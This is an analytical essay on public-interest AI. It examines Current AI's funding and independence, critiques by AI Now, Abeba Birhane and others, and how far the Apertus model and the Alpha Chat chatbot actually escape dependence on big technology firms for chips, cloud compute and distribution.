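Pooling the money is a better safeguard, because no single company can easily dictate to a foundation that also answers to France, Ford and MacArthur. Marcus's advice to keep a wide range of funders rests on the same logic. But a donor's influence also depends on the prospect of future gifts. Current AI still hopes to raise about $2.1 billion, and its staff may avoid offending a company that could supply a good part of it.

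Open releases also help, since anyone can look for flaws or bias in a published tool. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Computer Weekly that open source makes auditing easier and lets new developers into the market. However, inspecting published tools cannot reveal an audit that the foundation decided not to fund.

Some people in civil society welcomed the initiatives. Nabiha Syed, who runs the Mozilla Foundation, singled out Current AI and ROOST as progressive results of the summit, according to Digital Journal's *How to build AI as a force for social good*. She added that nonprofits and activists need a real part in decisions as well as an invitation, and that governments and industry now had to "turn words into action". Mozilla is not a neutral judge, since it was already helping to fund ROOST. It later contributed to Alpha Chat, and by then Mozilla's former head of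 AI strategy was running Current AI.

The economist Mariana Mazzucato has long argued that governments should attach conditions to public money when companies stand to profit from it. In her essay on the summit, *Resisting digital feudalism* (PubAffairs Bruxelles), she reasons that Google grew out of an internet that the American military had funded and Uber depends on satellite positioning that the US Navy paid for, yet such companies often avoid the taxes that would repay the public. The essay proposes shaping AI markets early and forcing the dominant platforms to disclose how their algorithms work.

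Mazzucato did not discuss Current AI, but her approach would suit it. France supplied about a quarter of the opening commitments, so it could insist that the foundation publish each donor's contribution, the rules for choosing its board and any restrictions companies placed on their gifts. Publishing this would cost almost nothing and would settle much of the argument about control.

### Who pays the critics

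The same scrutiny should apply to the critics, some of whom share funders with the foundation they criticise. In May 2026 AI Now and DAIR, where Moorosi works, each received $500,000 from the pooled fund Humanity AI, according to the Mellon Foundation's announcement. The MacArthur and Ford foundations belong to that pool and are also core partners of Current AI. Omidyar Network, which houses the AI Collaborative, also belongs to the pool.

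The overlap shows that a few large foundations fund both public-interest AI and research that questions it, but not that they have influenced either side. AI Now criticised the summit in February 2025, 15 months before this grant, so the grant cannot explain that criticism. Giving AI Now half a million dollars to study accountability would also have been an unlikely way to silence it. A subtler pressure is possible, since an organisation that relies on a few donors may hesitate to attack a project those donors are proud of. The critics fear the same pressure at Current AI, and in both cases the only evidence for it so far is that the money creates a motive.

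## The objection that public AI rests on corporate infrastructure and copies corporate aims

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, co-directors of the AI Now Institute, attended the Paris summit as delegates. In a statement for the institute, they wrote that they "strongly support" France's efforts to build an open and decentralised public-interest AI ecosystem, but they feared the project would fail without "an equally robust commitment to highlighting the major distortions in today's AI market".

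Kak and West's demand for "highlighting" is fairly modest, and they did not name a law or policy that would meet it. The AI Now Institute had been more specific four months earlier in *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024), a collection of essays and interviews. The institute recommended that governments, at a minimum, not give public money to companies that already dominate the market. It also recommended that any public funding, land, water or energy come with conditions on accountability, climate and labour, and that trade unions and affected communities help write those conditions.

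### How public money reaches the dominant companies

If Current AI paid a university in Dakar to train a model that gives health advice in Wolof, the university would probably have too few chips and rent them from a cloud company, so part of the grant would become that company's revenue. Answering questions also takes computing power, so the payments would continue for as long as people used the model. Patients would most likely find it through a phone, app store or search engine that a large technology company controls. Because the model would be open, the cloud company could also sell access to it without paying the university.

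This is roughly what Kak and West meant when they wrote in their statement that a few firms control both the infrastructure and the routes to customers, and are in the best position to "cannibalize value" from everyone else in the supply chain. Google, one of Current AI's core partners, is involved at every step. It designs AI chips, rents out computing power, and owns both Android and the leading search engine.

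The AI Now Institute's 2025 report *Artificial Power* explained why a smaller, public version of the same technology might not escape this. Around 2012, researchers found that they could greatly improve models by applying more data and computing power to existing algorithms. The largest technology companies had plenty of both and hired the people who knew how to use them. "Bigger is better" then became the field's working assumption, which suited those companies. They even backed the start-ups that seemed likely to challenge them. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. If those start-ups needed the cloud giants, a foundation with $400 million in commitments is unlikely to operate at large scale without them.

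The argument's last step, about absorption, is its weakest. The university in Dakar can still use an open model after a company copies it. The copying does harm only if the company's version draws away users or funding that the original needs, and AI Now's statement gives no example of that happening to a public model.

### What Alpha Chat is made of

Alpha Chat, the chatbot that Current AI and its partners launched in July 2026, is a good test of the argument because its builders were trying to avoid proprietary AI. It is the first milestone in a 12-month effort to build an AI product entirely from open-source components. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, the chatbot runs on Apertus. Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Current AI chose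 Apertus after an evaluation that covered its openness, governance, command of languages and the origin of its data.

The Swiss team trained Apertus on Alps, a supercomputer at CSCS, and the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* confirms that the team used it for the 2026 version too. The public therefore owns the training computer. The model comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), and learned from 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, according to *Swiss universities unveil fully open source AI model*. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the larger version. A single A100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would need about 640 years to do that at its theoretical top speed, so a university without a supercomputer would have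 had to rent a great many chips to train Apertus.

Alps runs on Nvidia processors, so public ownership does not end dependence on a dominant chip company. But Nvidia cannot raise the price of chips that CSCS has already bought, whereas a cloud company can raise what it charges customers. The dependence matters again when CSCS needs its next machine. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* contrasts the Swiss project with the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit that makes similarly open models but relies on Google and Nvidia for computing power. The contrast is fair about access, though both projects need Nvidia.

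The data are the most independent part. The European Open Source AI Index links to the main training sets, which are versions of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The Swiss team filtered out websites that had opted out and published lists of the blocked sites. About 40% of the training data is in languages other than English, including Romansh and Swiss German. In a talk at SUPSI (2026), a Swiss university, Imanol Schlag, who helps lead the project, said the model was trained only on public data. The team did not need access to a large technology company's private archive, and outsiders can check what data it used.

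Apertus is much less capable than the leading commercial models of late 2026, and its makers do not claim otherwise. They call it competitive with the top open models of the same size on the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website. Version 1.5 added reasoning and the ability to handle more than text, both of which commercial chatbots had offered for well over a year. Apertus may be good enough for the uses that the telecoms company Swisscom (2025) suggested at its launch, such as translation and educational tools, but people who need the most capable system still have to buy it from a company.

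### Who runs the model once it exists

The Next Web reports that one of the ten organisations behind Alpha Chat supplied its computing power, but neither that article nor EPFL's announcement names the supplier. EPFL says it neither operates the chatbot nor manages its users' data. Much more is known about Public AI, a separate nonprofit service that has offered Apertus to the public since September 2025.

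For its first month, Public AI set aside more than 115,000 hours on GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* compares this to what a city the size of Geneva uses in a month. The hours came from 20 clusters in at least five countries. According to Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026), Amazon's cloud business, AWS, provided 24 A100 chips in Zurich, worth about $124,000 in credits over three months. Running continuously, those chips would supply about 17,000 hours a month, or 15% of the total. A good deal of the traffic went instead to Exoscale, a cloud company, in Austria and to the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, a public institution in Germany.

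These figures support the defenders of public AI because they show that an open model did not have to depend on a single company. Public AI's *Try Apertus* lists further partners, including CSCS itself and Australia's National Computational Infrastructure. But leaving a supplier takes more than finding other chips. The team also used AWS software to manage logins and filter out abuse and personal data, and spent a lot of time working around incompatibilities. When the credits ended in November 2025, Public AI began running the smaller version of Apertus on Intel-based machines rented from AWS in the same region.

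Public AI's *Become an Inference Partner* told prospective partners that the organisation's pilot would show that public AI "can be done outside the orbit of big tech". Users whose questions went to Zurich saw a line saying that Amazon Web Services had served the answer. On this evidence, Public AI has reduced its need for Amazon but is not yet independent of it.

Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle. The AWS credits work out at about $2.40 per chip-hour, if the chips ran continuously. At that rate, 115,000 hours a month would cost about $3.3 million a year, close to the total of Current AI's first grants. Current AI could afford to rent that much capacity from suppliers of its choice. Public AI has instead relied on donated computing power to keep its service free, which puts the service at risk if donors lose interest. Smaller models would cost less to run, and the Swiss team has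 released 16 compact ones for organisations with limited hardware.

Finding users has been harder than finding chips. In the informal notes of a project meeting, *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025), the team recorded 1,534 active users of Public AI's service and considered the number "not very reliable". Even ten times that number would be tiny compared with the capacity of a Geneva-sized service. The count also excludes people who downloaded Apertus and ran it themselves, who may well be the more important group.

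Users mostly get the Apertus model from Hugging Face, a private company, and for version 1.5 they must log in there and accept conditions, according to Hack Apertus, a Swiss hackathon programme. Businesses can also get it through Swisscom. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its AI assistant, Lumo. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that this gave the researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time, a year after the original release. Companies with popular chatbots get such feedback every day and can use it to improve their products.

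Apertus frees its users from some kinds of corporate control. Anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it, and no company can withdraw it or secretly change it. But users still depend on Nvidia, and a service with many users will probably still rent some machines from a large cloud company. Kak and West's point about paths to market is the best supported. Public institutions built a working model and found spare capacity for it, yet few people seem to have used the public service.

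To show that the remaining dependence does damage, AI Now would need a case in which a supplier changed what a public project could do, for example by raising prices or refusing to allow a use. Current AI could strengthen its argument fairly easily by naming Alpha Chat's computing supplier, publishing the bill and moving the service to another provider as a test.

### Birhane's objection to the aim itself

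In her essay for the AI Accountability Lab, Abeba Birhane argued that public-interest technology is not about giving the public, civil society and researchers more computing power and data "to replicate corporate AI trends". She thought AI was "inherently conservative, exploitative, and inextricably entangled with capitalism", even if the public owned every chip it ran on.

She found that people usually mean one of three overlapping things by "public-interest AI":

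- **Public institutions build their own versions of corporate systems.** Her example was training large language models for European languages, which describes Apertus almost exactly.
- **Governments and charities apply AI to social problems.** Projects that use it to pursue the UN's Sustainable Development Goals belong here. Birhane thought many such problems needed political will and structural change, which software cannot supply.
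- **Developers make existing systems less biased or more representative.** Often this means collecting better training data. Birhane accepted that better data can improve a model, but a more accurate model can also make surveillance more effective.

Birhane's example for the last of these was health data. A large and representative collection could enrich a company that puts profit first without benefiting patients, and could even harm them. Tisné also used health data as an example, but to argue for spending on data. They agree that the data are valuable but differ on whether rules for sharing can ensure that patients benefit. Tisné's case depends on those rules working, and Birhane gave good reasons to doubt that good intentions alone would be enough.

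As alternatives, Birhane proposed accountability measures, including independent audits, with the results in public databases that regulators and campaigners can use, and more money for investigative journalism about AI. She also asked for databases of government AI systems, procurement contracts, military deals, lobbying, and the energy and water that data centres consume. Other proposals would give people more power to refuse AI, including unions of African data workers, legal action like the British group Foxglove's, and tools such as Glaze, which artists use to protect their work from AI training.

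Some of this is close to what Current AI already funds, such as audit tools, and Birhane's own list includes Māori language technology and "data and technology as public commons". She also conceded that it might be a mistake to call all the initiatives she criticised unhelpful. These points are hard to reconcile with her claim that AI is exploitative in anyone's hands. Her position makes more sense as a demand that the people affected start and control the work, and be free to reject AI altogether.

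The charge of copying corporate aims only partly fits Alpha Chat. The chatbot does not present itself as a person or encourage people to chat for as long as possible. It shows users how much time and energy they have spent and lets them delete all their data with one click. A company that earns money from attention would have little reason to build most of these features. But Current AI could have made almost anything, and it chose a general-purpose chatbot, the industry's best-known product, as its first milestone. Birhane could reasonably ask which people had said they needed another chatbot.

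### The critics' disagreement over public compute

To show that civil society shared her view, Birhane looked at how six organisations describe themselves: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Data & Society, AI Now, Access Now and Research ICT Africa. She found that none of them simply asked for more AI to fix the problems AI had caused. Even if that is true, it does not mean they reject public investment in AI. AI Now and Access Now supported the French effort with conditions, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, Gaia Marcus, welcomed Current AI.

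Other critics of the big companies want governments to build far more. Open Future, a European think tank that contributed to AI Now's 2024 collection, used *Toward Public Digital Infrastructure* (2024) to call for strategic public investment to counter a small number of American and Chinese corporations. Its EU policy proposals in *Purpose, Not Power* also supported public AI infrastructure, but with a clear purpose for each use and limits to keep the infrastructure sustainable.

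*Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, also calls on governments both to protect people from AI's risks and to steer the technology towards public value. According to Altiorem's summary, it proposes enforcing competition law against the dominant companies while building several public-interest alternatives, including open-source AI. This combination is close to the condition Kak and West set in Paris.

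AI Now moved closer to Birhane's position later in 2025. Its report *Artificial Power* complained that companies were using claims about "public-interest AI" to justify taking taxpayers' money, and that it was "not at all clear how this benefits the rest of society". One section is headed "It Is Time to Build—Just Not AI", and the report's road map calls for public-centred innovation "without AI at the center". AI Now did not withdraw its support for the French effort, and it allowed that the AI market might be organised for the public's benefit. But the report leaves little room for public models, which would probably surprise someone who had read only the February statement.

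Supporters of public AI reply that regulation cannot create an alternative to corporate AI. Ayah Bdeir told TechCrunch that if AI is going to change everyone's life, "there has to be a public alternative". An audit can show a hospital that a commercial model is biased, and a court can punish the company that sold it, but the hospital still has no other model to use unless somebody builds one.

Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, noted in *Mozilla President* (2026) that governments around the world were unnerved when the United States suspended access to Mythos, an advanced model from Anthropic. He argued that open source lets governments and companies own the infrastructure they build on. This is true of software, since nobody can switch off a model that a ministry already runs on its own machines. But he overstates the case for infrastructure as a whole, because the ministry still needs chips,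 and the United States also restricts exports of advanced ones.

Supporters of public compute still have to show that the people they mean to serve want these systems and will use them. Public AI's user numbers are discouraging, but they come from one early, unreliable count. Birhane would need to show that funding public models reduces funding for audits, unions and legal action, or that the models mostly strengthen the companies. Current AI funds both models and audit tools, so its published budgets could eventually provide some evidence on the funding question. It could also ask communities what they need before it chooses a product, and record when they turn AI down.
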